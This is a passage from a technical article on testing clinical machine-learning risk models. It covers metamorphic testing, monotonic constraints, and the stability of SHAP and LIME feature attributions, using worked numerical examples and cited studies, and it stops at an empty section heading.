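A patient whose oxygen saturation drops to 80 percent for two days will rarely keep a normal heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. If vital signs usually worsen together, a model can predict well while relying on only some of them. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) supports this. It removed one vital sign at a time from an XGBoost model for emergency patients and found considerable overlap between vital signs in predicting transfer to intensive care. The overlap was smaller for predicting death, where systolic pressure mattered more on its own.

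This may explain why the channel-wise LSTM did so much better when several vital signs were critical, but it can't explain why the logistic regression did much worse. The combined cases also may not have been realistic, because the team drew the six values at random from the critical ranges. Their Wasserstein distance from the training data, a measure of how far one distribution has to shift to match another, was 33.4, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set.

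The altered records also keep a healthy patient's measurement schedule, without the extra tests that worried staff would order. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that measurement patterns improve predictions beyond what the readings alone provide, so the altered readings and unchanged schedule give the model conflicting evidence.

Still, vital signs sometimes change alone, at least for a while. A patient who receives too much of an opioid may breathe very slowly while extra oxygen keeps the SpO2 normal. A model that doesn't respond to slow breathing could miss that patient, so the gap in the table is worth fixing even if a case lasting 48 hours is implausible.

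A hospital could build more realistic cases by taking the hour-by-hour changes in readings from real patients who deteriorated and applying them to the records of similar stable patients, so that related vital signs move together. Real cases can also show when a low prediction comes from the data rather than from a model that responds too weakly. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes a patient whose predicted risk never exceeded 18 percent in any of the models, because the recorded lab results didn't clearly reflect the deterioration. Making the models more sensitive to changes in those results would have helped little.

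### Metamorphic testing

Nobody knows the correct risk score for an altered record, but it's often possible to say which way the score should move. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks the relation between two outputs instead of checking either one against a correct answer. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose three kinds of relation, where f(x) is the original score and f(x′) is the score after the change:

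- Increasing: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 0.01
- Decreasing: f(x′) ≤ f(x) + 0.01
- Invariance: |f(x′) − f(x)| < 0.05

Twelve candidate relations for intensive care each have a clinical guideline or other source supporting them. One is that a 5-point fall in SpO2 should not lower the predicted risk of deterioration. Others concern a rise in lactate to above 4 mmol/L, or a faster heart rate together with a lower systolic pressure. The temperature rule covers values above 38.3 °C and below 36 °C, since both can be signs of sepsis.

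In the invented model, a fall in SpO2 from 92 to 87 raises the risk score from 0.235 to 0.455, so the model satisfies the relation. Even this modest relation has exceptions. Some patients with chronic lung disease have a target saturation of 88 to 92 percent, and if such a patient is at 97 because of too much oxygen, a fall to 92 is an improvement. Wu's team plans to have intensive care doctors review every relation and to drop or revise those with less than 80 percent agreement, but the review has not happened yet.

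A larger weakness of the increasing relation is that an unresponsive model can pass it. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.10 satisfies it because the score never falls, and it satisfies the other two relations as well. To detect such a model, the tester has to require a minimum rise, such as 0.5 in log-odds for a 5-point fall in SpO2. The invented model would pass with a rise of 1.00, while the version with a coefficient of 0.05 would rise by only 0.25 and fail. Clinicians would have to choose the minimum, just as they choose a decision threshold.

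Log-odds are also a better scale than probability for setting the tolerance. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01 in probability, a score can halve from 0.02 to 0.01 without violating the increasing relation, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 violates it even though the risk has hardly changed.

### A pilot with 61 patients

Wu's team tried the method on 303 heart patients from Cleveland, using 61 of them for testing. The three models were a logistic regression (AUROC 0.871), a random forest (0.900) and a small neural network (0.849). The table gives the share of test patients for whom each model violated the expected relation. ST depression is a change in the heart tracing during exercise that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart.

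| Change | Expected effect on risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age + 5 years | no fall | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure + 15 mmHg | no fall | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol + 30 mg/dl | no fall | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression + 1.0 | no fall | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | no change | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

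Several of the rates that look alarming have explanations other than a flaw in the model. Sex is a real predictor of heart disease, which men tend to develop earlier than women, so a good model may well give a different score when the sex changes. The prediction should stay the same when a change carries no medical information, such as a new record number or a correct conversion between units.

The logistic regression's percentages are also less informative than they look. Raising blood pressure by 15 mmHg changes the model's log-odds by the same amount for every patient, so the direction is wrong for everyone or for no one. The rate is 67.2 percent rather than 100 percent because the tolerance excludes small decreases. The other patients probably had scores close to 0 or 1, where the same change in log-odds has little effect on the score.

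A more serious doubt is whether the pilot's labels are reversed. The pilot reports heart disease in 54.5 percent of patients, but *Heart Disease Databases* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1988) lists 139 Cleveland patients with disease and 164 without, or 45.9 percent with disease. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* page, the source for the data, uses 0 for no disease and higher numbers for disease. A copy that circulates online reverses this and codes 165 of 303 patients as 1 for no disease, which is the same 54.5 percent that the pilot reports as having disease.

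If the pilot used that copy, its models were predicting the absence of disease. Their scores should then fall when ST depression increases, which would explain why all three models "violated" the expected relation so often. The AUROC would look normal because the training and test labels would both be reversed. The method would have detected an error that the AUROC missed, but the error would be in the labels rather than in the models' medical reasoning.

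The team also introduced a deliberate error by reversing the sign of every blood pressure value, so that 130 became −130, and retrained the models on the altered data. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for blood pressure fell to zero, a drop of 31 to 67 percentage points.

That drop came from a filter that removes medically impossible records. Adding 15 to −130 gives −115, which is below the filter's minimum of 80, so the filter excluded all 61 patients and left none to test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that losing every test case is itself a warning sign. It is, but a simple check for negative blood pressures would give the same warning. Retraining also let the models adapt to the error, as in Hearn's study of heart rates and step counts, so there was little change for the AUROC to measure. It would be more useful to test a model on corrupted new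 data without retraining it.

### Why a learned direction can differ from a clinical rule

A model that describes its training data correctly can still move its prediction in the opposite direction from a clinical rule, usually because treatment changed the patients' outcomes. For example, models trained on pneumonia patients learned to predict a lower risk of death for those with asthma, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care.

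The same can happen with a lab value. Suppose that 12 of 100 patients with a lactate between 2 and 4 mmol/L die, but only 8 of 100 with a lactate above 4, because staff treat the second group immediately. A model trained on these patients will predict a lower risk for the group with the higher lactate. It differs from the clinical rule because it estimates what will happen after the usual care, whereas the rule describes how ill the patient is now. The prediction is accurate as long as staff keep treating such patients immediately, but it becomes dangerous if they start to rely on the score and delay treatment when it is low.

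A successful model can cause this problem in later versions. If alerts for falling SpO2 lead to prompt treatment, more of those patients survive, and a model retrained on their records may learn a weaker response to falling SpO2. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes simulations based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two institutions. In the simulations, retraining could improve a model's performance at first but then make it decline further, because using the model had changed how patients' data related to their outcomes.

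The direction a prediction moves can also depend on whether related features change, because a coefficient describes only the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. Cheon and colleagues tested this on a liver transplant score using 1,000 simulated patients. They added cancer to each patient's record and checked whether the part of the score that estimates survival without a transplant moved in the wrong direction. For patients aged 40 to 59, it did in about 10 percent of cases when related lab values also varied, but in more than 50 percent when only the cancer features changed. A metamorphic relation should therefore state which other features may change.

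### What monotonic constraints can repair

A monotonic constraint lets a model's score move in only one direction as a feature increases. In a logistic regression, the developer fixes the sign of the coefficient. In a tree model, the training algorithm rejects any split that would put the predictions in the wrong order, and limits later splits so that they preserve the correct order.

Constraints work well against accidental reversals. For example, a tree model might predict a risk of 0.30 at an SpO2 of 90 but 0.27 at 89, because the few training patients with a reading of 89 happened to do well. A constraint removes that dip for every patient, whatever their other readings, whereas a metamorphic test can detect it only in the patients it includes.

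A constraint doesn't guarantee an adequate response, because a prediction that never changes with the input also satisfies it. If the data favour a coefficient with the forbidden sign, training usually sets it to zero, and the model stops responding to that input. In the lactate example, a constrained model would give both groups the combined risk of 10 percent. The score would no longer fall as lactate rises, but it still wouldn't show how dangerous a high lactate is without treatment.

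Some vital signs are dangerous when they are either too high or too low. Requiring the predicted risk to only rise or only fall with temperature would make the model wrong about either hypothermia or fever. Pias's logistic regression had this problem with every vital sign, since it could raise the risk at only one end of the range. The developer can avoid it by replacing temperature with two features, degrees above 38 °C and degrees below 36 °C, and requiring the risk to rise with each.

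A constraint may have to cover many features. That model summarised each vital sign with six statistics, including the mean, minimum and standard deviation, over seven parts of the 48 hours, which makes 42 features for SpO2 alone. If only one of these means were constrained, the other 41 features could still lower the predicted risk when saturation falls.

Pias and colleagues suggest checking extreme readings against fixed clinical rules before the model runs. A rule that raises an alert whenever SpO2 stays below 85 percent would work even if the model's prediction didn't change in response to such low readings. But it would add a second threshold, where a difference of one percentage point could again determine whether the alert appears.

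## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

The explanation for a prediction can change even when the alert decision does not. With an SpO2 of 92 percent, the invented patient's attributions are 0.80 for SpO2, 0.72 for heart rate and 0.30 for lactate. If the probe reads 93 percent instead, the attribution for SpO2 falls to 0.60 and heart rate has the largest attribution. The risk score drops from 0.235 to 0.201, and the model raises no alert in either case.

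The new ranking is correct. The attributions have to add up to the difference between the patient's log-odds and the reference patient's, which is 1.82 at the first reading and 1.62 at the second. An explainer that returned 0.80, 0.72 and 0.30 both times would look perfectly stable, but the second set of attributions would be wrong because it would still add up to 1.82. A faithful explanation must change when the score changes, so a stability test should not aim for zero change.

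For methods whose attributions add up to the log-odds, the absolute changes in the attributions must total at least the absolute change in the log-odds. Here both are 0.20. A larger total can also be correct. In the earlier table, the effects of an SpO2 of 93 and a lactate of 2.5 cancel out, so the log-odds stay the same while the attributions change by 0.40 in total.

Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation should follow an unstable model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, but they think the answer for an unstable model depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see every input that affected the output, including irrelevant ones, while someone trying to understand the illness needs reasons that hold across similar patients, so the explanation may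 have to be more stable than the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should differ wherever the model behaves differently. That is the safer rule for a hospital test, because an explainer that smooths over the model's instability would hide a fault.

### Measure the explainer's own noise first

A hospital team can separate explainer sampling noise, the variation between repeat runs on the same record, from the effect of a perturbation in four steps:

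1. Explain the original record at least 20 times, changing only the random seed, and calculate the differences between pairs of runs for each feature.
2. Explain the altered record with the same model, settings and reference.
3. Count a change in an attribution only if it is larger than 95 percent of the differences from step 1.
4. Note whether the patient's class held or flipped, and report the two groups separately.

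Suppose an explainer estimates the invented patient's attributions with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two runs on the same record then has a standard deviation of 0.07, and 95 percent of these differences are smaller than 0.14. The fall of 0.20 in the SpO2 attribution exceeds this limit, so it counts as a real change. A rise in heart rate from 104 to 107 adds only 0.09 to its attribution, which could be noise if the team compares single runs. If the team averages ten runs for each record, the limit drops to 0.04 and the 0.09 counts too. But if nurses will see the result of a single run, the team should test single runs.

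The same noise affects the ranking. If the errors in the two attributions are independent, heart rate will rank above SpO2 in about 13 percent of runs on the unchanged record and in about 96 percent of runs with an SpO2 of 93. Reporting both percentages is more informative than reporting that the top feature changed in one comparison.

Using the same random seed to explain the original and perturbed records gives both the same random draws. Much of the noise then cancels, which makes this a sensitive test of whether the explainer responds to the perturbation at all. Using different seeds shows what staff would see in practice. Some methods, such as exact SHAP for tree models, have no sampling noise, and one repeat run is enough to confirm that.

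### Is the ranking reliable before anything changes?

If two features swap places whenever the explainer runs again, their order on the original record means little. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure this without altering the record. They run the explainer 50 times for each patient, estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions, and calculate how far any two distributions, p and q, are apart:

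separability = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher of the two curves)

The first area is the area under the lower of p and q at each attribution value, and the second is the area under the higher. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions that don't overlap score 1. A method is k-stable for a patient if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen limit, which is 0.9 in the paper.

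With the assumed standard deviation of 0.05, the invented patient's SpO2 and heart rate have a separability of only 0.73, while both are almost completely separate from lactate. The explanation is therefore only 1-stable, which is uninformative because a group of one feature has no other feature to overlap with. The attributions for SpO2 and heart rate would have to differ by about 0.13, instead of 0.08, for their separability to pass the limit of 0.9.

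A second version of the measure compares the features on a list with those left off it. For the invented patient, an alert that named SpO2 and heart rate as the two main reasons would be reliable by this version, but an alert that named only SpO2 would not. A hospital could use this result to decide how many reasons to show and whether to rank them.

Conti and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on four public datasets. With a random forest trained on diabetes data, SHAP had the higher k for all 50 people, because its sample was large enough to give nearly identical attributions every time. On heart disease data, SHAP had the higher k for 32 people and LIME for 13, with 5 ties. Five runs gave similar results to 50 in most cases, so a few runs are often enough to check stability.

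A high k doesn't mean an explanation is correct, because an explainer that always returned the same arbitrary list of distinct numbers would get the highest possible k. A low k doesn't mean the explanation is wrong either, since two features may contribute equally. The measure also can't show how a measurement error would change the explanation, because the input never changes.

### What each measure captures and misses

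The table applies six measures to the invented patient when SpO2 rises from 92 to 93. In the formulas, n is the number of features and d is a feature's change in rank.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in magnitude | new attribution − old attribution | −0.20 for SpO2, 0 for the others | whether the order changed |
| Sign agreement | share of top features on both lists with the same sign | 3 of 3 | changes in size or order |
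| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0.50 | size, and swaps at the top of a long list |
| Kendall correlation | (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs | 0.33 | size, and where in the list a swap occurs |
| Top-k overlap | share of the k top features found on both lists | 0 for k = 1, and 1 for k = 2 | order within the top k, and everything below it |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | size of change in explanation / size of change in input | 0.20 per point | whether the change was correct |

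Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed top-k overlap, which they call "feature agreement", and sign agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations disagree. Twenty-one named different top features, 19 named opposite signs and 18 named a different order. All but one thought attribution sizes from different methods were not directly comparable. A stability test can still compare sizes, because it uses the same method to explain two versions of one record. The data scientists worked in technology and finance, and clinicians might answer differently.

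Rank correlations are hard to interpret for models with many features. If the top two of 40 features swap places, the Spearman correlation is 0.9998 and the Kendall correlation is 0.997, but an alert that shows only the top reason would show a different one. If the 20 least important features reverse their order, the Spearman correlation falls to 0.75, although the part of the list that a nurse would read stays the same. The top-3 overlap is therefore more useful for an alert with three reasons. Krishna's team also defines rank agreement, the share of top positions held by the same feature on both lists. The invented patient's top two features swap places, so their overlap is 1 but their rank agreement is 0.

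Testers often rank attributions by absolute value, so a feature whose attribution goes from 0.80 to −0.80 keeps its rank. Sign agreement detects this reversal, but it also detects trivial ones. In the invented model, heart rate has an attribution of 0.03 at 81 and −0.03 at 79. The team should ignore sign changes in attributions this close to zero.

The Lipschitz ratio depends on the units of the input. If the record stored SpO2 as 0.92 instead of 92, the ratio would be 20 instead of 0.20. Dividing each input by its measurement error avoids this problem. With the errors assumed earlier (1 point of SpO2, 2 beats per minute and 0.1 mmol/L of lactate), the ratios are 0.20, 0.06 and 0.05. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the highest ratio among inputs close to the original. They see no single ideal value and use the ratio only to compare methods. The methods have to be compared on the same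 model, because in a linear model the ratio is the coefficient. A model that responds more strongly to SpO2 will have a higher ratio even if its explanations are exact.

Agarwal's team proposes dividing by the change in the model's output instead. One version of this measure, relative output stability, is the largest value of this ratio among nearby inputs:

(percentage change in the explanation) / (change in log-odds)

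For the invented patient, the SpO2 attribution falls by 25 percent and the log-odds fall by 0.20, so the ratio is 1.25. The formula divides by the change in output because the explanation should change when the score does. But when a better SpO2 and a worse lactate cancel out, the log-odds don't change, so the formula divides by a tiny constant and gives an enormous result even though the explanation is correct. The formula also can't handle a feature whose original attribution is zero, such as an SpO2 equal to the reference value.

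No single measure is enough. For most alerts, a team could report how much each attribution changes beyond the noise, in log-odds, and the top-k overlap, where k is the number of reasons staff see.

### Keep flipped cases separate

As the invented patient's readings showed, the leading reason can change without the classification flipping, and vice versa. The attribution formula doesn't include the decision threshold, so the attributions don't jump when the predicted risk crosses it.

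Some software explains whichever class the model predicts, which creates an artificial jump in the explanation when the predicted class changes. In a two-class model, the attributions for "low risk" are the negatives of those for "high risk", so every sign reverses. Always explaining the log-odds of the bad outcome avoids this.

The two groups also affect staff differently. If an alert holds while its reasons change, a nurse may see two explanations for the same alert, but a new alert may have no earlier explanation to compare. The measures from Agarwal and colleagues include only altered records whose predicted class stays the same. A hospital that follows this rule should report how many records it excluded, because a model whose predicted class often changes could otherwise appear to have stable explanations.

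### Large changes in size with little change in rank

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used a noise control like the one above to study a change in preprocessing. A random forest predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Patel kept the model fixed, divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Patel then explained the predictions for the same 120 people using LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features.

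Dividing ages into three bands of equal width had the largest effect and changed people's ages by an average of 6.4 years. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by a median of 0.0215, or about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. This was 59 times the typical difference between two runs on the original data. Across all six ways of dividing the ages, this ratio ranged from 2.4 to 59. LIME's change was larger than its own noise in only two of the six.

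The rankings hardly changed overall. The median Spearman correlation never fell below 0.979, and the median top-3 overlap was always 1. With 12 features, a correlation of 0.979 results when one feature moves two places and two others move one place each. Even so, age, the feature under test, changed rank for 80 percent of people under KernelSHAP with the three equal bands, so a correlation over all the features can stay high even when the tested feature changes rank.

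At most 7 of the 120 predictions flipped. For 45 to 94 percent of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same but the change in KernelSHAP's age attribution was larger than 95 percent of the differences between repeat runs. Checking that a model's classifications stay the same after a software update is therefore a poor way to tell whether its attributions have changed in size.

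The ratio of 59 is high because KernelSHAP's noise was only 0.00036, and the change in attribution was modest. With fewer samples, the noise would have been greater and the ratio smaller for the same change. The ratio therefore shows that the change was larger than noise would explain, but how much it might matter is better judged from its size, 2 percentage points.

Patel tested a preprocessing change, not measurement error. The model received different ages, so part of the change in attributions was a correct response. Putting ages into bands also changed the recorded ages in KernelSHAP's reference sample, which an error in one patient's reading would not do. The nearest hospital equivalent would be recording age in bands or blood pressure to the nearest 10 mmHg. The study covers one dataset, one altered feature and one kind of model, so its figures can't be used to predict how explanations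 of a sepsis model would behave.

Feature rankings can change more when every input changes. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added random noise of 2 to 20 percent of a standard deviation to all features in data on wine, beans and rice. They explained random forests with the exact version of SHAP, which has no sampling noise. The average Kendall correlations were 0.74 for wine, 0.82 for beans and 0.88 for rice. For the 11 features in the wine data, 0.74 means that about 7 of the 55 pairs changed order. They count an explanation as stable if the correlation is at least 0.7, but an explanation could meet that standard even if a different feature moved into first place.

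### The choice of reference

Changing the reference changes the attributions for the same patient. If the hospital changed the invented model's reference SpO2 from 96 to 94, the attribution for a reading of 92 would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, and heart rate would have the largest attribution.

The reference must therefore stay fixed during a stability test, for the same reason that the preprocessing must. If the software recalculated the reference after the team lowered every SpO2 value by one point, the invented patient's SpO2 attribution would stay at 0.80 even though the log-odds had risen by 0.20.

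The reference also determines which question the explanation answers. An average patient is a sensible reference for explaining why someone's risk is high. But a nurse who already knows a patient is ill may need to know why the risk has risen since the last ward round. The best reference is then the same patient at the time of that round.

Suppose that six hours ago the invented patient had an SpO2 of 93, a heart rate of 90 and the same lactate of 2.1, which gave a risk score of 0.142.

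| Explanation | SpO2 | Heart rate | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk, compared with the reference patient | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| Rise in risk over six hours | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.62 |

SpO2 contributes most to the current risk, but heart rate contributes most to the rise. Heart rate would still contribute most to the rise if the current SpO2 were 91 or 93, so this ranking is less sensitive to a one-point error. The attributions for the rise are noisier, however, because they depend on two readings. If each SpO2 reading has an independent error of 1 point, SpO2's attribution for the rise has a standard deviation of 0.28, which is larger than the attribution itself. A constant error, such as a probe always reading two points high, cancels out of the rise but remains in the explanation of the current risk.

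### Explaining a rise in risk

An early study of this approach, *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019), adapted integrated gradients by building a reference from the patient's own record. The reference keeps everything up to the earlier time and replaces each later result with the last one recorded before that time. If a patient's temperature was 100.1°F before the earlier time and 100.2°F and 100.9°F afterwards, the reference uses 100.1°F for both later readings.

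The reference keeps the times of the later measurements, so the explanation covers the change in the values but not the effect of extra testing. As a result, the attributions may not add up to the full rise in predicted risk that the doctor sees.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on patients from MIMIC-III, using a system that raised alerts based on the predicted risk of death in hospital. The system raised an alert when the risk was at least 0.2 and at least 1.5 times its level 12 hours after admission. An intensive care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts. Each explanation method picked three recent results, and the reviewers judged whether these showed that the patient had got worse.

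| Method | Share of picks that reviewers accepted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with the patient's earlier values as reference | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |
| Recent results with the highest odds ratios | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Ordinary gradients, recent results only | 0.31 | 0.23–0.39 |
| Random choice of recent results | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |

In one patient with suspected sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent. The adapted method picked diastolic pressure, which had fallen from 72 to 55 mmHg, mean pressure, which had fallen from 95 to 74 mmHg, and low urine output. The reviewers accepted all three. A method based on changes in odds ratios picked an oxygen level of 100 percent, which had not changed. The doctor who described the case suspected that this reading signalled risk only because patients on ventilators often have it.

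The results support using the patient's own earlier values, but the advantage over the simple odds-ratio method is well within the margin of error. The reviewers judged clinical relevance, not stability or faithfulness to the model. The alerts and explanations came from different models, so a pick could be medically sensible without having caused the alert. No one tested whether the picks would change if the patients' values were altered slightly.

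More recent methods also divide an explanation by time. *DynSHAP* (2026) assigns an attribution to each combination of feature and time, while *DynSurvX* (2026) first gives each feature a total and then divides it among time intervals. If a lactate result posts an hour late, its attribution may move from one interval to the next while the total for lactate stays almost the same. A top-k overlap calculated on the separate intervals would count this as a new reason, so in a stability test the team should compare the totals for each feature before comparing the intervals.

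## Why do explanations change when the prediction does not?

The reasons given for a prediction, even a confident one, can change when the patient's record and risk score stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a neural network gave a 94 percent chance of being a bad credit risk. The researchers ran KernelSHAP five times on the same model and record. Two of the runs had no top-three feature in common, and no feature reached the top three in more than three runs. Most applicants in that dataset had steadier explanations.

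### Near-equal attributions

Two features can swap places only if their attributions vary by enough to close the gap between them. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance of a swap is

chance of a swap = Φ(−gap / standard deviation of the difference)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For the invented patient's SpO2 and heart rate, the gap of 0.08 and the standard deviation of 0.07 give the 13 percent chance mentioned earlier.

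The gap between attributions can be even smaller for a patient at low risk, because all the attributions are small. With an SpO2 of 95, a heart rate of 86 and a lactate of 1.5, the invented model gives a risk of 0.068 and attributions of 0.20 and 0.18. The same noise would reverse the order of these two attributions in 39 percent of runs, although the patient's risk is far below the alert threshold.

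In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) checked the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. The variation in their test came from retraining the model, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Gap divided by standard deviation | Pairs | Predicted swaps | Observed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
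| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The formula works well except for the closest pairs, where it predicts too many swaps. It is therefore reasonable to require a gap of at least twice the standard deviation before an alert ranks one reason above another.

### Random sampling in the explainer

KernelSHAP randomly draws background records, whose values replace those of the features it leaves out. If the model has many features, it also randomly samples which combinations of features to test. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness by explaining each prediction five times with the model fixed. The table shows their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with 100 randomly drawn background records per run.

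| Dataset | Features | People tested | Leading feature differed among the five runs | Leading feature differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 84 | 54.8% | 36.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

The attribution values changed little overall. On both credit datasets and the diabetes data, almost no pair of runs differed by more than the team's reference for randomly allocated attributions. The team suggests that such small changes could reorder the attributions because many were nearly equal, but it did not measure the gaps between attributions within individual explanations.

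The German Credit data have 16 features, which form 65,536 combinations, and each KernelSHAP run tested at most 1,024 of them. When the background included all 790 training records, no records were chosen at random, but the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons between runs for the two neural networks. Sampling the combinations probably caused these remaining differences. The diabetes data have only 256 combinations, so KernelSHAP could test them all, and with the full background the disagreement fell to almost zero.

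### The choice of background patients

The Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features, so KernelSHAP could test all 1,024 combinations of them. The high disagreement on this dataset must therefore come mostly from the background records.

In the invented model, the reference values of 96 for SpO2 and 80 for heart rate are averages, and the averages of 100 randomly drawn background patients will differ slightly from these. If SpO2 has a standard deviation of 2.2 points among patients and heart rate one of 15 beats per minute, the sample averages have standard deviations of 0.22 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the coefficients gives each attribution a standard deviation of about 0.045. SpO2's attribution is larger than heart rate's by 0.08, which is only 1.3 times the standard deviation of the difference, so heart rate ranks first in about 10 percent of runs. With 1,600 background patients,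 the order would almost never change. The risk score stays at 0.235 in every run because the model doesn't use the background patients to make its prediction.

Larger backgrounds also made explanations more consistent in practice. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed between runs in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 background records and in 19 percent with 1,600. However, larger backgrounds take longer to compute. One run with 100 records took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly 10 seconds per person. If the time rises in proportion to the number of records, 1,600 would take more than two minutes per person.

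Replacing the training records with 100 cluster centres, found by a method called K-means, takes less computation and greatly reduced the differences between runs, but it also changed the explanations. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for randomly drawn records. A hospital that checked only whether repeat runs agreed would choose K-means and get a different list of reasons for most patients.

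### Steps and interactions in the model

A small change in a reading can also change the attributions without changing the score. Suppose a tree model adds 0.60 to the log-odds if SpO2 is below 93 or heart rate is above 100. For a patient with an SpO2 of 92 and a heart rate of 101, either reading alone is enough to add the 0.60. SHAP adds the features in both orders. Each time, the first feature gets the full 0.60 and the second gets 0, so each feature's average is 0.30.

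If the heart rate is 100 instead, a difference of one beat per minute, only SpO2 meets its condition. The model still adds 0.60, so the prediction is the same, but the explanation now attributes the whole 0.60 to SpO2 and none to heart rate.

Both explanations are correct for this model. Averaging repeated runs wouldn't remove the jump, since no random sampling is involved. A hospital team can find such jumps by varying one reading at a time and recording the attributions as well as the score. If the jumps are common within ordinary measurement error, the remedy is to make the model smoother rather than the explainer.

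### Correlated features and retraining

When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models with different random seeds to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Two of these, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance had a flip rate of 48 percent across the models, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

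XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on perimeter, it captures most of the information that perimeter shares with area, so later trees gain less from splitting on area. With another seed, the first tree may split on area instead. A random forest builds its trees independently, so it divides importance more evenly between the two features.

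Two features must be both closely correlated and similarly important for their ranking to be unstable. In the same data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 percent, because one is clearly more useful than the other.

Part of the instability came from the experiment's design, since each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When the team kept both sets fixed, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

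None of these reversals came from a changed measurement. If a hospital keeps the same trained model and uses an exact explainer, the same record gets the same ranking. When the developer retrains the model, such as for a software update, the ranking can change because features are correlated.

### Why no ranking can satisfy three reasonable requirements

Caraker's paper turns this observation into a theorem. When equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders, no feature ranking can meet all of these requirements:

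- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

To prove this, suppose one version of a model gives systolic blood pressure a larger attribution than mean arterial pressure, and another version does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the two pressures higher, and a stable ranking has to put the same one higher for both versions. The ranking is then unfaithful to the version that relies more on the other pressure.

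Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The logic is simple, so the result depends almost entirely on the premise that such opposing models exist. They argue that these models must exist if the features are interchangeable in the data and training treats the features alike apart from random variation. Few clinical features are perfectly interchangeable, so most flip rates will be below 50 percent. The theorem also doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for the one model a hospital is using, though that ranking may change when the model is retrained.

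The breast cancer rankings use each feature's average importance over many patients, while an alert explains the prediction for one. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for individuals are at least as unstable on average, but they assume that the gap in importance between two features is the same for one patient as for the group. The gap may be much larger for a patient with one very abnormal reading, so individual rankings need to be tested separately. In the paper's simulation of loan decisions with 25 models, 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants got a different top reason depending on the model.

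The team also retrained models on 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them, including six of the nine related to health care. But a dataset counted as unstable if even one pair of correlated features switched order in more than 10 percent of models. A dataset with many features has many pairs that could meet that standard, and the unstable pair may rank too low to appear in an alert.

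### Blood pressure and kidney function

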